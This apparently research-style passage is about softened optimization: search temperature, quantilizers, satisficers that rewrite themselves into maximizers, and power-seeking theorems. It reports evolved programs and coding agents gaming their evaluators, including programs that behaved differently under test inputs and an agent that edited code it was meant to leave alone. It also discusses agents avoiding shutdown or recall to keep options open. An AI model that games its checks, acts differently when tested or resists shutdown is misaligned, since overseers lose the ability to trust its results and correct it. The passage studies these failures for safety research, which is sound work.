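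After the search, the program can sample a move according to its visits. *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) gives the usual formula, in which $T$ is the temperature:

$$P(a)=\frac{N(a)^{1/T}}{\sum_b N(b)^{1/T}}.$$

At a temperature of 1, the program plays A, B and C with probabilities of 90, 8 and 2 percent. At 0.5, it squares the visit counts, giving 810,000, 6,400 and 400, so the probabilities become 99.2, 0.8 and 0.05 percent. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero sampled its moves in proportion to their visit counts during training, but played the most visited move when researchers tested its strength.

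This temperature has no effect on the search itself, as *Search-contempt* (2025) notes. The search, however, has a large effect on the final pick. If $K$ is the total at which the moves balance, rearranging the formula gives each move's share of the visits:

$$\frac{N(a)}{N}\approx\frac{c}{\sqrt{N}}\cdot\frac{Q(a)}{K-s(a)}.$$

With the same priors and values but a million visits, move A's share rises from 90 to 99.6 percent. More computing time therefore brings the program closer to argmax, even at the same temperature.

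Suppose a network error gives a bad move a value of 0.9, while every other move is worth 0.5. The bad move's prior is only 1 percent. Once the search tries the move, the move's share of 1,000 visits settles at about 92 percent, so at a temperature of 1 the program will play it about 92 percent of the time. A lower prior would delay the first visit but hardly change the final share.

Looking ahead can also correct an error. If the bad move loses a piece three moves later, the search will probably find the loss, and the move's average value will fall. But looking ahead won't help if the network makes the same mistake about all the later positions. Likewise, a van planner that simulates the whole drive on its faulty map will never encounter the pedestrians.

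### What sampling moves costs

In *On Strength Adjustment for MCTS-Based Programs*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2019) measured how much strength a Go program loses when it samples its moves. They wanted to give human players opponents of a suitable level. Their program, ELF OpenGo, first excluded every move with less than a tenth of the top move's visits, then sampled from the rest. The table shows the loss in Elo, a rating scale on which a 400-point lead means winning about ten games for each one lost.

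| Final pick | Loss in Elo | Games the unsoftened program should win |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | 153 | 71% |
| Temperature 1 | 237 | 80% |
| Even draw from the remaining moves | 644 | 98% |

Each rating comes from 250 games against a common opponent, and the margins of error are wide enough that the difference between the first two rows could be due to chance. The filter also mattered, because strength fell quickly when the researchers allowed moves with very few visits. The search visits some moves only to test whether they are good, so a low visit count doesn't mean that a move is a safe alternative. In the example above, the filter would exclude both B and C.

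Removing the search weakens play far more than softening the final pick does. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates that the program KataGo is about 1,762 Elo points stronger with 512 simulations per move than with no search. Even the most random pick in the table lost only about a third as much, though the comparison is rough because the programs are different. A softened pick seems to keep most of the strength that the search adds. If the search is exploiting an error in the score, the softened pick will probably keep most of that exploitation too.

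Even slight randomness can make a planner lose more games. When AlphaZero played a version of Stockfish with a fixed book of opening moves, Silver and colleagues randomized some of AlphaZero's own openings to avoid repeating the same game. They reported that AlphaZero lost more often as a result.

Sampling by visits also doesn't make a program play more like a person. *Strength Estimation and Human-Like Strength Adjustment in Games* compared several tree-search programs and found that the one that sampled by visits matched human moves least often. People wouldn't necessarily choose the moves that a search ranks second or third.

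### Exploits in evolutionary search

Evolutionary search starts with a population of candidates, copies the high scorers with random changes, scores the copies and repeats. For decades, it has produced candidates that score well because the score is faulty. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from more than 50 researchers.

In work published in 1994, Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could walk, scoring them by their average speed over ten seconds. The search produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over instead of walking, and some added a somersault to travel further. Sims had to let each creature settle before measuring its speed.

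Other exploits relied on errors in a simulator. In 1997, Robert Feldt used evolution to design a system for stopping aircraft as they landed on a carrier. The search almost immediately found near-perfect solutions. They applied such a large force that the number overflowed the computer's memory and became zero, which the simulator treated as a gentle landing. In another project, physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put every atom at the same point. The physicists corrected their model, but the next search broke a different physical law.

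People wrote these simulators by hand, but a planner can also learn a model of the world from data and use it to predict the results of its plans. A learned model can have similar errors, and a search for the best predicted result will favour plans that benefit from them.

A single candidate can corrupt the scores of a whole pool. GenProg, a system for repairing faulty programs, scored each candidate by comparing its output with target files. One candidate deleted the files. Because of a flaw in the test, that candidate and all the others then received perfect scores, although they still didn't work. Picking at random from the top scorers would have been no better than argmax, since every candidate had the top score.

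Adding a check can give the search a new target to optimize. Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutated program separately and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Programs that stopped copying when given the test inputs took over the population. When Ofria made the test inputs match the normal ones, programs evolved that used their speed-up only some of the time, so they sometimes passed by chance. He solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent.

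In each of these cases, researchers tried to correct the score, the simulator or the test. None of these remedies softened the final pick, so the cases provide no direct evidence of how much softening would have helped.

### Coding agents that exploit their evaluators

Newer systems use language models to write the changes. AlphaEvolve, for example, prompts a model to improve a program, scores the result automatically and builds on the programs that score well. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments with AlphaEvolve over three months. The study describes exploitation of the score as a frequent failure pattern. In one case, the system exploited the score by creating a new type of list and changing what its "length" meant. One participant said that when the search seemed to be doing well, it was often cheating.

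An AI reviewer caught many common loopholes before a search began, but new ones still appeared. The mathematicians inspected the results, corrected the scoring rule and restarted the search. They did not soften the choice among finished programs.

In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) found that more capable models exploited the evaluator at higher rates. They warn that one exploit with an inflated score can become the parent of most later programs, which makes the rest of the search almost meaningless. In their system, a second AI agent inspects each new program, and any it flags as exploits cannot become parents.

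That system's search was already somewhat soft. It kept five separate populations and reserved some effort for exploration instead of always building on the best program. Such settings help a search avoid getting stuck on one early success, but they don't keep it close to a trusted base distribution, so even a randomly chosen member of an evolved population may descend from an exploit.

In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), researchers evolved programs that decide which parts of a text a language model should keep in its limited working memory. Two of the first four runs scored 95.6, the score for keeping everything, because their programs did keep everything. The programs could do this because the evaluator never checked whether they stayed within the memory limit.

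The researchers added the check, but a later run produced another exploit by changing code that the search was supposed to leave alone. They discarded that program, from round 1,264, and reported one from round 1,073 instead. This changed the final choice through inspection rather than chance. Inspection can remove an exploit completely if someone recognizes it, whereas a random draw only makes the exploit less likely to be chosen.

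### Search that stays close to people

Designers can also build the restraint into the search. KL-regularized search, for example, penalizes the planner for departing from a base distribution while it compares plans. Ordinary tree search does something similar through a bonus that pulls visits toward the prior with a strength of about $c/\sqrt{N}$. A large $c$ keeps the planner near its prior, and a small $c$ brings it close to argmax.

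If the prior comes from human games, this pull makes the program play more like a person. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, trained or reused networks that imitate people and added 50 simulations per move. The table shows how often the program's top choice matched the move a person had played.

| Players | No search | $c=10$ | $c=5$ | $c=2$ | $c=1$ | $c=0.5$ |
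|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.2% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 49.5% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 53.6% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 53.8% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.1% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 58.1% | 57.1% |

A little search made the programs better at predicting people, probably because people also look ahead. The stronger chess players planned more, so a smaller $c$ predicted them best. Search also made the programs much stronger. With some settings, they won more than 90 percent of games against the same network without search and still predicted people better than it did.

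Jacob and colleagues then studied Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory and usually need one another's help. Everyone writes orders secretly and reveals them at the same time. In the version they used, players cannot talk, so they have to infer one another's intentions from moves.

The method, called piKL, gives each player an objective: the expected score minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from a policy that imitates people. As with the KL penalty in training, the best response to fixed expected scores is exponential sampling, with $\lambda$ as the temperature. The planner applies this sampling to all seven players in every round of the search, rather than only once at the end. Its predictions about the other players therefore stay close to human behaviour, and it calculates scores from those predictions. The planner also considers at most 30 orders per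 player, drawn from those most likely under the imitation policy.

With a penalty of $\lambda=0.1$, the program predicted human orders about as well as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much. With a milder penalty of $\lambda=0.001$, it scored about 5 percent higher than search with no penalty and also predicted human orders better.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, used a similar penalty during training as well. They tested the resulting agent, Diplodocus, in 200 games with 62 people, with one program against six people in each game. Two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third among the 43 participants who played at least five games. DORA, which learned only by playing itself, ranked 32nd. Three expert players who reviewed the games without knowing which program was which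 all chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest. The margins of error were too wide to show that it was better than the best people.

After the first turn, Diplodocus chose its orders with very little restraint ($\lambda=0.0001$), so restraint in its own moves does not explain this success. Scores run from 0 to 1, so an order that people would choose once in 100,000 times needed to score only about 0.001 higher than the alternatives to be chosen half the time. Restraint was stronger in training and in the agent's predictions of other players. Knowing how people behave was useful because the agent needed their cooperation.

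These games are also a better test of how much restraint lowers the score than of whether it makes the search safer. The program's estimates could be wrong, but the final score measured exactly what the designers wanted. No experiment here used a faulty goal and checked whether staying close to human play prevented the search from exploiting it.

### Do planners that don't maximize lose?

A common objection to softened planners is that few developers will use them because they will lose to planners that maximize. The Go results partly support this, since sampling moves at a temperature of 1 lowered playing strength by 237 Elo points. In a two-player game, the opponent benefits from every mistake. A company whose software sometimes chose the third-best route might similarly lose customers.

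Selective search can beat broad search, but the evidence for this doesn't show that a softened choice beats argmax. Defenders of restraint argue that searching for the highest score wastes effort, because there are too many possible plans to check and a capable planner has to decide which ones to examine. AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining about 60,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. Ishibashi and colleagues found that, with the same computing budget, their agents did better when they thought longer about fewer algorithms. However, both systems still favoured the highest scorers among the options they examined.

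The other reply is that a search for the highest score will also find the score's worst errors. AI safety researchers have debated whether a practical planner would do this. One participant compared planning to generating pictures of faces. If an image generator produces 10,000 ordinary pictures and a flawed face detector picks the best five, those five will probably still show faces, because the generator rarely makes the strange patterns that would fool the detector. Similarly, a planner that builds on methods it has used successfully may never generate a plan that exploits errors in its score.

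An opponent pointed out that picking one picture in 10,000 is only about 13 bits of selection. If engineers trained the generator to score highly on the detector, it would probably learn to produce the strange patterns. Many planners learn to propose plans this way. Suppose an AI is meant to collect diamonds, but its score slightly overrates blue ones. Training will then favour actions that lead to blue diamonds, and if the AI later finds blue paint, it may paint its diamonds.

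The opponent also asked why the plans that a limited search leaves out should be the harmful ones. A better model of the world would help the planner find exploits as well as good plans. A search restricted enough to be safe would do little useful work. The two did agree that a planner that considers every possible future and samples among them with an exponential rule would need a score without exploitable errors, even though its final choice is softened.

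Go also shows that a very strong player can have serious weaknesses. KataGo with 512 simulations per move has an estimated rating more than 600 points above the best human player's. Yet *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, reports that people have beaten superhuman Go programs with an adversarial method. Ordinary opponents rarely reach the positions in which these programs fail, so a high rating is little evidence of how well a program would do against someone who looks for those positions.

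How much a company loses by restraining its planner therefore depends on what counts as success in the competition. If customers choose a delivery company by its predicted arrival times, the company whose planner has the faulty map will win business by promising times it can't meet. It will lose that advantage if customers choose by when their parcels actually arrive, because its vans will be stuck among pedestrians while vans on routes that looked slower arrive on time. A company loses out to competitors for using an exploit only when the harm becomes visible soon enough and falls on that company.

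## Repeated choices and plans that contain optimizers

When the van's planner softened its search one leg at a time, each leg could make a path up to five times as likely, and these factors multiplied. They can also multiply when a planner acts day after day, even if each choice is mild. The case for softening assumed that the planner makes a single choice and that its plan contains nothing that optimizes harder than it does. Many planners meet neither condition, because they act repeatedly and their plans include running other software.

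### Ten mild choices in a row

A quantilizer makes no action more than $1/q$ times as likely as under the base distribution. If it quantilizes separately at each of $T$ steps, the limit for a whole course of action is

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T)\le \left(\frac{1}{q}\right)^{T} Q(x_1,\dots,x_T).$$

For $q=0.1$ and ten steps, that factor is ten billion. Suppose drivers skip the morning brake check on one day in ten, independently of other days, and those are their fastest days. A 0.1-quantilizer that makes a new choice each morning skips the check every day. If one missed check is harmless but ten in a row lead to brake failure, drivers would cause a failure in one ten-day period out of ten billion, while the planner would cause one in every ten-day period.

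If each day's harm depends only on that day's choice, the factor by which the planner raises the risk does not multiply from day to day. The planner that drew evenly from the top 1 percent of a million routes used the market 0.1 percent of the time. Over 250 working days, it has a 22 percent chance of at least one market trip, compared with 0.25 percent under the base distribution. The risk has grown with time, but the ratio between the two probabilities is still below 100.

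The huge factors matter when harm comes from a combination of steps, because a limit on each step can permit a disaster that a limit on the whole sequence would prevent. Taylor imagined a program that buys or sells one share every minute, with a base distribution that makes each equally likely. Another computer records the trades as ones and zeros and, after a million of them, runs the record as a program. If the trades spelled out the code of a hostile AI, the computer would start it. A policy of always choosing the trades that spell out this code would make each trade only twice as likely as under the base distribution, but the whole sequence $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ times as likely. Taylor did not expect quantilizing each trade separately to produce this sequence.

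### One draw over the whole course of action

The safer method is to rank complete policies and draw once from the top fraction. The planner can still react to events, because a policy specifies an action for every situation. With $q=0.1$, the brake failure happens at most once in a billion ten-day periods. Carey defined quantilizing for multi-step tasks this way, with a whole policy as the action and its total over an episode as the score.

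The quantilising agent of Everitt and colleagues also chooses only once. Choosing among four good places and one corrupted one, it settles in the corrupted place 20 percent of the time. If it chose again each day, it would have an 89 percent chance of visiting that place at least once in ten days. This risk would be much worse if a single visit did permanent damage.

Drawing once is safer partly because it optimizes less. Taylor compared the two methods on a pair of independent choices. Here is the comparison for two delivery days, with the drivers' scores spread evenly from 0 to 100 each day:

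| Method | Average total score | Largest factor for any pair of routes |
|---|---|---|
| Separate draws from each day's top eighth | 187.5 | 64 |
| One draw from the top eighth of pairs | 166.7 | 8 |
| One draw from the top 1/64 of pairs | 188.2 | 64 |

For the same limit of 64, the single draw does slightly better. But the advantage of a fixed $q$ shrinks as the task gets longer, because good and bad days average out. Over ten days, a course of action drawn from the top tenth averages about 66 points a day, while separate daily draws from the top tenth average 95. To average 95 with one draw, the planner would have to draw from roughly the best 1 in 1.4 billion ten-day courses, which is impractical by random sampling.

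The planner also has to predict results over the whole period, and it has less evidence about what is normal. Ten years of records contain about 2,500 working days but only 250 separate ten-day periods. Gillen hoped to avoid this problem by building long plans from parts, then accepting or rejecting whole plans so that the accepted ones had the right overall frequencies. For this to work, the parts would have to be nearly independent, or correcting the frequencies would have to take little computation. Gillen had not yet worked on either problem.

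### Quantilal control

Vanessa Kosoy, who researches the mathematics of AI alignment, found a version for repeated choices that a computer can calculate efficiently. It applies to a finite Markov decision process, a model with a finite number of situations and actions and known probabilities for what happens next. Each situation has a score and may also have a penalty that the planner doesn't know. Kosoy assumed only that the penalty averages at most $\eta$ points under a reference policy, such as the drivers' habits.

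Let $Z_P(i)$ be the share of time that the planner spends in situation $i$, and $Z_Q(i)$ the share under the reference policy, with later steps counting for less. Kosoy proved that the planner's guaranteed value is

$$\sum_i Z_P(i)\,s(i)-\eta\,\max_i\frac{Z_P(i)}{Z_Q(i)}.$$

The second term depends on the situation whose share of time has grown by the largest factor. If drivers spend 2 percent of their time on the ring road and the planner spends 20 percent there, the factor is 10. With $\eta=0.5$, that lowers the guarantee by 5 points. If drivers spend 0.001 percent of their time in the market and the planner spends 1 percent there, the factor is 1,000 and the guarantee falls by 500 points.

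These factors don't multiply from day to day, because the formula compares shares of time, much as Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty does. Kosoy called the policy with the best guarantee "quantilal". Linear programming finds it in time that grows polynomially with the size of the model, so the calculation isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. The policy's choices don't need to depend on the past, but some of them usually have to be random.

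Kosoy's planner is less simple than the original quantilizer, which samples from the top of a ranking. The planner can choose only among the divisions of time that some policy could produce. A van, for example, can't spend more time on one street without also driving the streets that lead to it. As a result, no simple top fraction describes what the planner chooses.

The more serious loss is in the assumption about harm. Each penalty applies to a single situation, so the formula misses harm that depends on a sequence unless the model's situations record that sequence. If they record only the latest trade, a hostile program with about as many ones as zeros spends half its time in each situation, just as the base distribution does, and the formula does not distinguish the two. Recording all the previous trades would solve this, but a million trades have $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible histories,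 so even an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the number of situations would be impractical.

The brake checks are easier to handle because the designers only need to include the number of days since the last check. A ten-day gap then becomes a situation that drivers almost never reach. But the designers have to know that this number matters. Kosoy's method also requires a correct model of how the world responds, and extending it to agents that have to learn such a model was left as future work.

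### Becoming a maximizer in order to satisfice

Delegation can remove a limit on optimization in a single step, whereas repeated choices weaken it gradually. In 2011 Stuart Armstrong described a satisficer whose target is an expected total of nine paperclips, which a 90 percent chance of having made ten would meet. He argued that if the satisficer can rewrite its own code, turning itself into a maximizer is a very easy way to reach the target.

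He reasoned that, unless others punish maximizers, a maximizer expects at least as many paperclips as a satisficer because it makes the best available choice every time. So a satisficer with a complicated strategy that would succeed could instead become a maximizer and let the maximizer carry out the strategy. This may be less work for an agent that can easily change its own code.

One objection is that a satisficer that already expects nine paperclips has no reason to become a maximizer. Armstrong's comparison shows only that such an agent would find the change acceptable, not that it would prefer it. Whether the agent would change also depends on how satisficing is defined. An agent that takes the first acceptable plan becomes a maximizer only if its search finds that option before any other acceptable plan. An agent that minimizes its own effort might readily choose it. Arbital compares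 this to a very intelligent person who gets lazy and builds an AI to do the work. If the agent had to count its successor's effort as its own, this option would no longer be attractive.

A commenter then described a game show in which a satisficer does have a reason to change. The contestant, Sally, has a target of nine paperclips. The show begins with a coin toss, and if she loses it she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she turns those down she gets ten. As a satisficer, Sally will accept the nine because they meet her target. As a maximizer, she would wait for the ten. Before the toss, her expected totals are

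$$\tfrac12(8)+\tfrac12(9)=8.5 \quad\text{as a satisficer,}\qquad \tfrac12(8)+\tfrac12(10)=9 \quad\text{as a maximizer.}$$

Only the second meets the target, so she rewrites herself before the toss.

Sally's difficulty comes from applying her threshold again at every step. If she chose a whole policy at the start, she could decide to refuse the first offer without changing the kind of agent she is. With a target of nine, she would still act as a maximizer would, since no other policy would reach that target.

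A slightly lower target leaves room to avoid maximizing. Dima and colleagues note that an agent that starts as a satisficer can do this in more situations under their algorithm than an ordinary satisficer would. Suppose Sally wants an expected total of at least 8.75. The possible totals run from 8.5 to 9, so her aspiration is 8.75 to 9, with a midpoint three-quarters of the way up the range. If she wins the toss, the range becomes 9 to 10, and the rule described earlier gives her a new aspiration of 9.625 to 9.875. Always taking ten would now exceed her aspiration, so she has to choose between the two prizes at random, accepting the first offer between 12.5 and 37.5 percent of the time.

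### Small lapses that grow

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied a close relative of the satisficer. Their agent accepts any action whose expected value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and it can rewrite itself at any time. It earns between 0 and 1 point per step and values each later step less by a factor of $\gamma$. In the worst case, the value it loses by step $t$, compared with an agent that cannot rewrite itself, is

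$$\min\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the most the agent could lose is 10 points. The loss starts at 0.01 and reaches about 0.1 by step 23, 1 by step 45, and the full 10 by step 67. Because of discounting, a change that ruins all results from step 67 onwards lowers the agent's estimated value at the start by less than 0.01, so the agent accepts it.

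An agent that always picks the best action by a slightly wrong score does not deteriorate like this. If the score is off by at most 0.01 per step, the agent never loses more than 0.2 points, because it rejects any change that scores even slightly worse. This seems to favour argmax over a softened choice, but only if errors are small everywhere. That assumption excludes exploit plans, which are the reason for softening.

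The growing loss is also a worst case. Tětek and colleagues assumed an agent with unlimited control over its own code and no human operators to correct it, and they did not claim that every such agent would do this badly. A near-optimal agent that chose at random among acceptable changes might seldom pick a ruinous one, but the result shows that its threshold alone doesn't prevent it from doing so.

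### Agents with an upper limit

Armstrong later looked for agents that would not become maximizers. In *Not all non maximisers become maximisers* (2017), he gave an agent both a lower and an upper limit on expected utility. A maximizer will meet the lower limit if anything can, but it may exceed the upper one.

In one example, the agent sees two random numbers between 0 and 1 and receives whichever it chooses. Always taking the larger averages 2/3, and choosing at random averages 1/2. An agent that must stay very close to 25/48 could take the larger number when both are above 1/2 and otherwise choose at random, since

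$$\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac56+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac14=\tfrac{25}{48}.$$

(Armstrong gives 19/48 because of an arithmetic error.) This policy doesn't maximize any natural utility function. But if the permitted range is around 2/3, the agent has to maximize.

*Agents that don't become maximisers* gives another example, with three actions worth 0, 5 and 10 and an agent that wants an expected utility between 4 and 6. Someone removes one action at random, and the agent must choose between the other two. If it has to fix its choices in advance without randomizing, it needs circular preferences. It can choose 0 over 5, 5 over 10 and 10 over 0, or reverse all three choices, and either policy averages 5. Any policy that ranks the actions consistently averages less than 4 or more than 6. A maximizer ranks its options consistently, so this agent cannot reach its target by becoming one.

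As with aspirations, an upper limit on expected utility still allows extreme behaviour. Armstrong conceded that the agent might combine a highly optimized policy with deliberate inefficiency. If utility runs from 0 to 1 and the permitted range is 0.8 to 1, a plan to seize every available resource with a 90 percent chance of success has an expected utility of 0.9, which is within the range. He concluded that the design was not really better than a satisficer in this respect.

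### Rules that approve only of themselves

These examples involve two easily confused properties. An agent is reflectively consistent if it approves of building a successor that makes decisions the way it does. It is reflectively stable if it approves only of such successors. *Reflective stability*, a reference article, gives the example of an agent that values only paperclips. Its goal is stable because a successor with any other goal would probably make fewer paperclips.

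The same article classifies the satisficer as consistent but not stable, because a satisficer approves of another satisficer that would meet the target, but also of a maximizer that would. Armstrong disagreed that satisficers are consistent, because in some situations a satisficer prefers to become a maximizer. In Sally's game, for example, she would miss her target as a satisficer, so she doesn't approve of remaining one. A satisficer is therefore consistent only when satisficing would meet its target.

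The missing stability matters because the agent's mildness then depends on what it happens to build or rewrite. According to Arbital, reasoning has many steps at which taking the top-ranked option is just as easy as taking a random good one. An agent that doesn't object to maximizing may start doing it at any of these steps. Armstrong described his agents with an upper limit as highly unstable too. He expected them to quickly rewrite themselves into something else, though usually not into maximizers.

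Quantilizers come closer to stability. Arbital's main reason for interest in them is that a quantilizer isn't indifferent between staying a quantilizer and becoming or building a maximizer. Its rule doesn't single out maximizers, but its cap applies to plans that create them. If one in a million ordinary plans delegates the task to a powerful maximizer, a 0.01-quantilizer chooses such a plan at most once in 10,000 choices. The cap limits how often the quantilizer abandons its own rule but doesn't rule it out.

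The cap on how much a quantilizer can raise an action's probability protects only against things people rarely do. Plans that use a strong optimizer tend to score well. If one in 200 ordinary plans uses one, and those plans score highest, a 0.01-quantilizer will choose such a plan half the time and a 0.005-quantilizer will always choose one.

### When ordinary plans run optimizers

People already use strong optimizers for everyday work. Many drivers follow routes that software chose, as the couriers in Shanghai often did. If drivers use a routing program on 60 percent of days, a planner that imitates them will do the same, and a 0.1-quantilizer may use it every day.

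This may be acceptable while the program can only suggest routes and people have years of experience with it. It becomes a problem if a new version is far more capable or controls more than the route. "Run the routing program" is still a common plan, so the cap on rare plans doesn't restrain it, even though running the program now has different consequences. The quantilizer's guarantee still holds, but only relative to people who follow their old habits, which are now dangerous.

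A base distribution learned from text can also introduce optimizers. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* warns that a language model asked to write as a very capable biologist might instead write as a deceptive AI pretending to be one. Taking more samples and keeping the best makes this unlikely author more likely to appear. One commenter thought unsafe training data was a more important problem than the safety lost by selecting among samples.

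Designers could try to remove every plan that uses an optimizer, but they would have to decide what counts as one. Arbital points out that even a thermostat forces part of the world toward a chosen result. A less drastic rule, which Arbital suggests as a possible definition of a mild plan, might allow a planner to build only systems as mild as itself. But the caps can multiply even under this rule. If a 0.1-quantilizer chooses a plan that runs another 0.1-quantilizer, the final action can be up to 100 times as likely as if people had made both choices.

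The planner's own choices can also change the base distribution. Another commenter suggested feeding a model's outputs back into its training, so that its standard for a fairly good biologist would gradually rise. The commenter hoped this would be safer than asking for a superhuman biologist directly. Jermyn was not much reassured, because a gradual path might still lead from an average person to a very dangerous system.

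Suppose a delivery company retrains its planner each year on the routes that a 0.1-quantilizer chose the year before. Routes through the market start at 1 in 100,000 and have the highest scores, so their share grows tenfold each year. After five years, every route goes through the market. The company can prevent this by always training on the original human records, but those will slowly become outdated as streets and customers change.

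## Does a softened choice seek power less?

The case for softening depends on exploit plans having the very highest scores and many acceptable plans scoring nearly as well. That may not be true when the harm is power-seeking. An agent seeks power if it chooses actions, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, that keep more outcomes within its reach. If most good-enough plans begin with such actions, a planner that passes over the top-scoring plan will probably still seek power.

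Suppose a dispatcher can recall a driverless van. If the van obeys, it ends the day at the depot. If it ignores the recall, it can end the day at any of 99 other addresses. Unless the van's goal involves the depot, the highest-scoring address will usually be one of the 99, and so will the second-best and the tenth-best.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of this idea for agents that always act optimally. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, then showed that the agents don't have to be optimal. People had mostly worried that satisficers might build maximizers, but this result applies even to satisficers that never do.

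### One cherry against two other fruits

In Turner's illustration, a robot can take a cherry on one side, or go to the other side and take an apple or a banana. Its utility function gives the fruits the values 10, 5 and 0 in one of six possible orders, or relabellings. The cherry has the highest value in two of them, so a maximizer takes the cherry in those two and goes to the other side in the remaining four.

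The theorem extends this to any rule that meets two conditions. First, if two options, such as the cherry and the apple, swap utilities, they must also swap probabilities. Second, the rule must be at least as likely to choose from a set as from any part of it, so "an apple or a banana" must be at least as likely as "an apple". Ordinary probabilities always meet the second condition, so only the first excludes any rules.

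Take a utility function $u$ for which the rule is more likely to choose the cherry ($c$) than the apple ($a$) and banana ($b$) combined. Let $u'$ be the same function with the values of the cherry and apple swapped. Then

$$p(\{a,b\}\mid u')\ \ge\ p(a\mid u')=p(c\mid u)\ >\ p(\{a,b\}\mid u)\ \ge\ p(a\mid u)=p(c\mid u').$$

The first condition gives the two equalities, and the second gives the two "at least" signs. Under $u'$, the rule therefore favours the other side. Swapping the cherry with the banana gives a second function under which the rule also favours that side.

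These two functions must be different, because the apple has more than half the probability in one and the banana has more than half in the other. For the same reason, two different functions that favour the cherry cannot lead to the same swapped function. So at least twice as many relabellings favour the apple or the banana as favour the cherry.

In general, if the larger side contains $n$ copies of the smaller one, at least $n$ times as many relabellings favour the larger side as favour the smaller. The larger side is therefore at least as likely to be chosen as the smaller one in at least $n/(n+1)$ of all relabellings. This fraction is two-thirds in the fruit example and 99 percent for the van.

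After the outcomes are renamed, a copy has to match the original exactly, so having more options is not enough. Suppose one side offers a certain cherry and the other offers two gambles, one with a 70 percent chance of an apple and a 30 percent chance of a banana, and one with those odds reversed. Neither gamble is a copy of the certain cherry. If the fruits are worth 10, 8 and 0 in some order, a cherry worth 10 beats both gambles, and so does a cherry worth 8, because the gambles' expected values are then 7 and 3. A maximizer therefore takes the cherry in four of the six relabellings, even though the other side has twice as many options.

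### Checking the softened rules

The softened rules meet the first condition if they depend only on the options' values. A satisficer that picks with equal probability among the fruits worth at least 3 meets it. So does exponential sampling when every fruit has the same base probability, since it then weights each one by $e^{u/T}$. Best-of-$k$ draws fruits with equal probability and then compares their values, and a quantilizer with a uniform base distribution ranks fruits by value. Turner and Tadepalli proved that the theorem covers all four.

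The table gives the chance that each rule picks the cherry.

| Rule | Cherry worth 10 | Cherry worth 5 | Cherry worth 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argmax | 100% | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Satisficer, threshold 3 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Exponential sampling, $T=1$ | 99.3% | 0.7% | under 0.01% | 33.3% |
| Exponential sampling, $T=10$ | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% | 33.3% |
| Best of two random draws | 55.6% | 33.3% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
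| Quantilizer, $q=0.5$ | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0% | 33.3% |

The satisficer shows why ties matter. It favours the two fruits in only two of the six relabellings, is evenly split in the other four, and never favours the cherry.

Each fruit takes each value equally often, so each averages one-third under every rule. By the same reasoning, the van obeys the recall 1 percent of the time on average under any of these rules.

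Softening changes which goals lead the van back to the depot. If the depot is the highest-scoring address, argmax always sends the van there, but a satisficer that picks at random from the ten best addresses does so only one time in ten. If the depot ranks second to tenth, argmax never sends the van there, while the satisficer still does so one time in ten. Softening therefore makes the van obey less often when the depot ranks first and more often when it ranks just below first.

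Turner and Tadepalli proved the same power-seeking tendency for any rule that depends only on the options' expected utilities, including one that always picks the worst option. Turner concluded that the difficulty with such agents is what he called retargetability, rather than maximizing too hard. People can point a retargetable agent at almost any outcome by changing its utility function, and most outcomes may require power.

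### Random outcomes and random actions

Turner uses the video game Pac-Man to address whether random behaviour is also dangerous if picking at random among good outcomes tends to lead to power. In the game, the player moves through a maze and avoids ghosts. Suppose going left leads to a ghost, which kills the player, and going right leads to a cherry or an apple. A player who picks one of these three endings at random and steers toward it survives two times in three. In the full game, almost every ending requires surviving the first few moves, so this player would nearly always avoid the ghost.

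The theorem counts outcomes that the agent can deliberately bring about, and random actions rarely lead to most of them. A Pac-Man player who presses buttons at random will bump into walls until a ghost catches them. Turner and Tadepalli draw a similar contrast between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a randomly chosen destination.

The same distinction applies to softened planners. A satisficer that scores complete plans picks a good one at random, then follows it. A planner that adds a little randomness to each action may never reach an outcome that takes a long, careful sequence of steps, but it would also be bad at most useful tasks.

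Turner and Tadepalli worked through a larger example in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game about an explorer in a temple full of traps. The explorer starts in a room with five possible actions, including climbing down a ladder. If the reward depends only on the first action, at least four times as many relabellings favour the other four actions as favour the ladder. But if the explorer will die unless it climbs down, most goals about later events favour the ladder, because most of those events require the explorer to be alive.

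The next example is an explorer whose reward depends only on what the screen shows after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible if the explorer leaves the first room, because it can visit other rooms, collect more items and earn different numbers of points. If $n$ times as many screens require leaving as don't, at least $n$ times as many relabellings favour leaving as favour staying.

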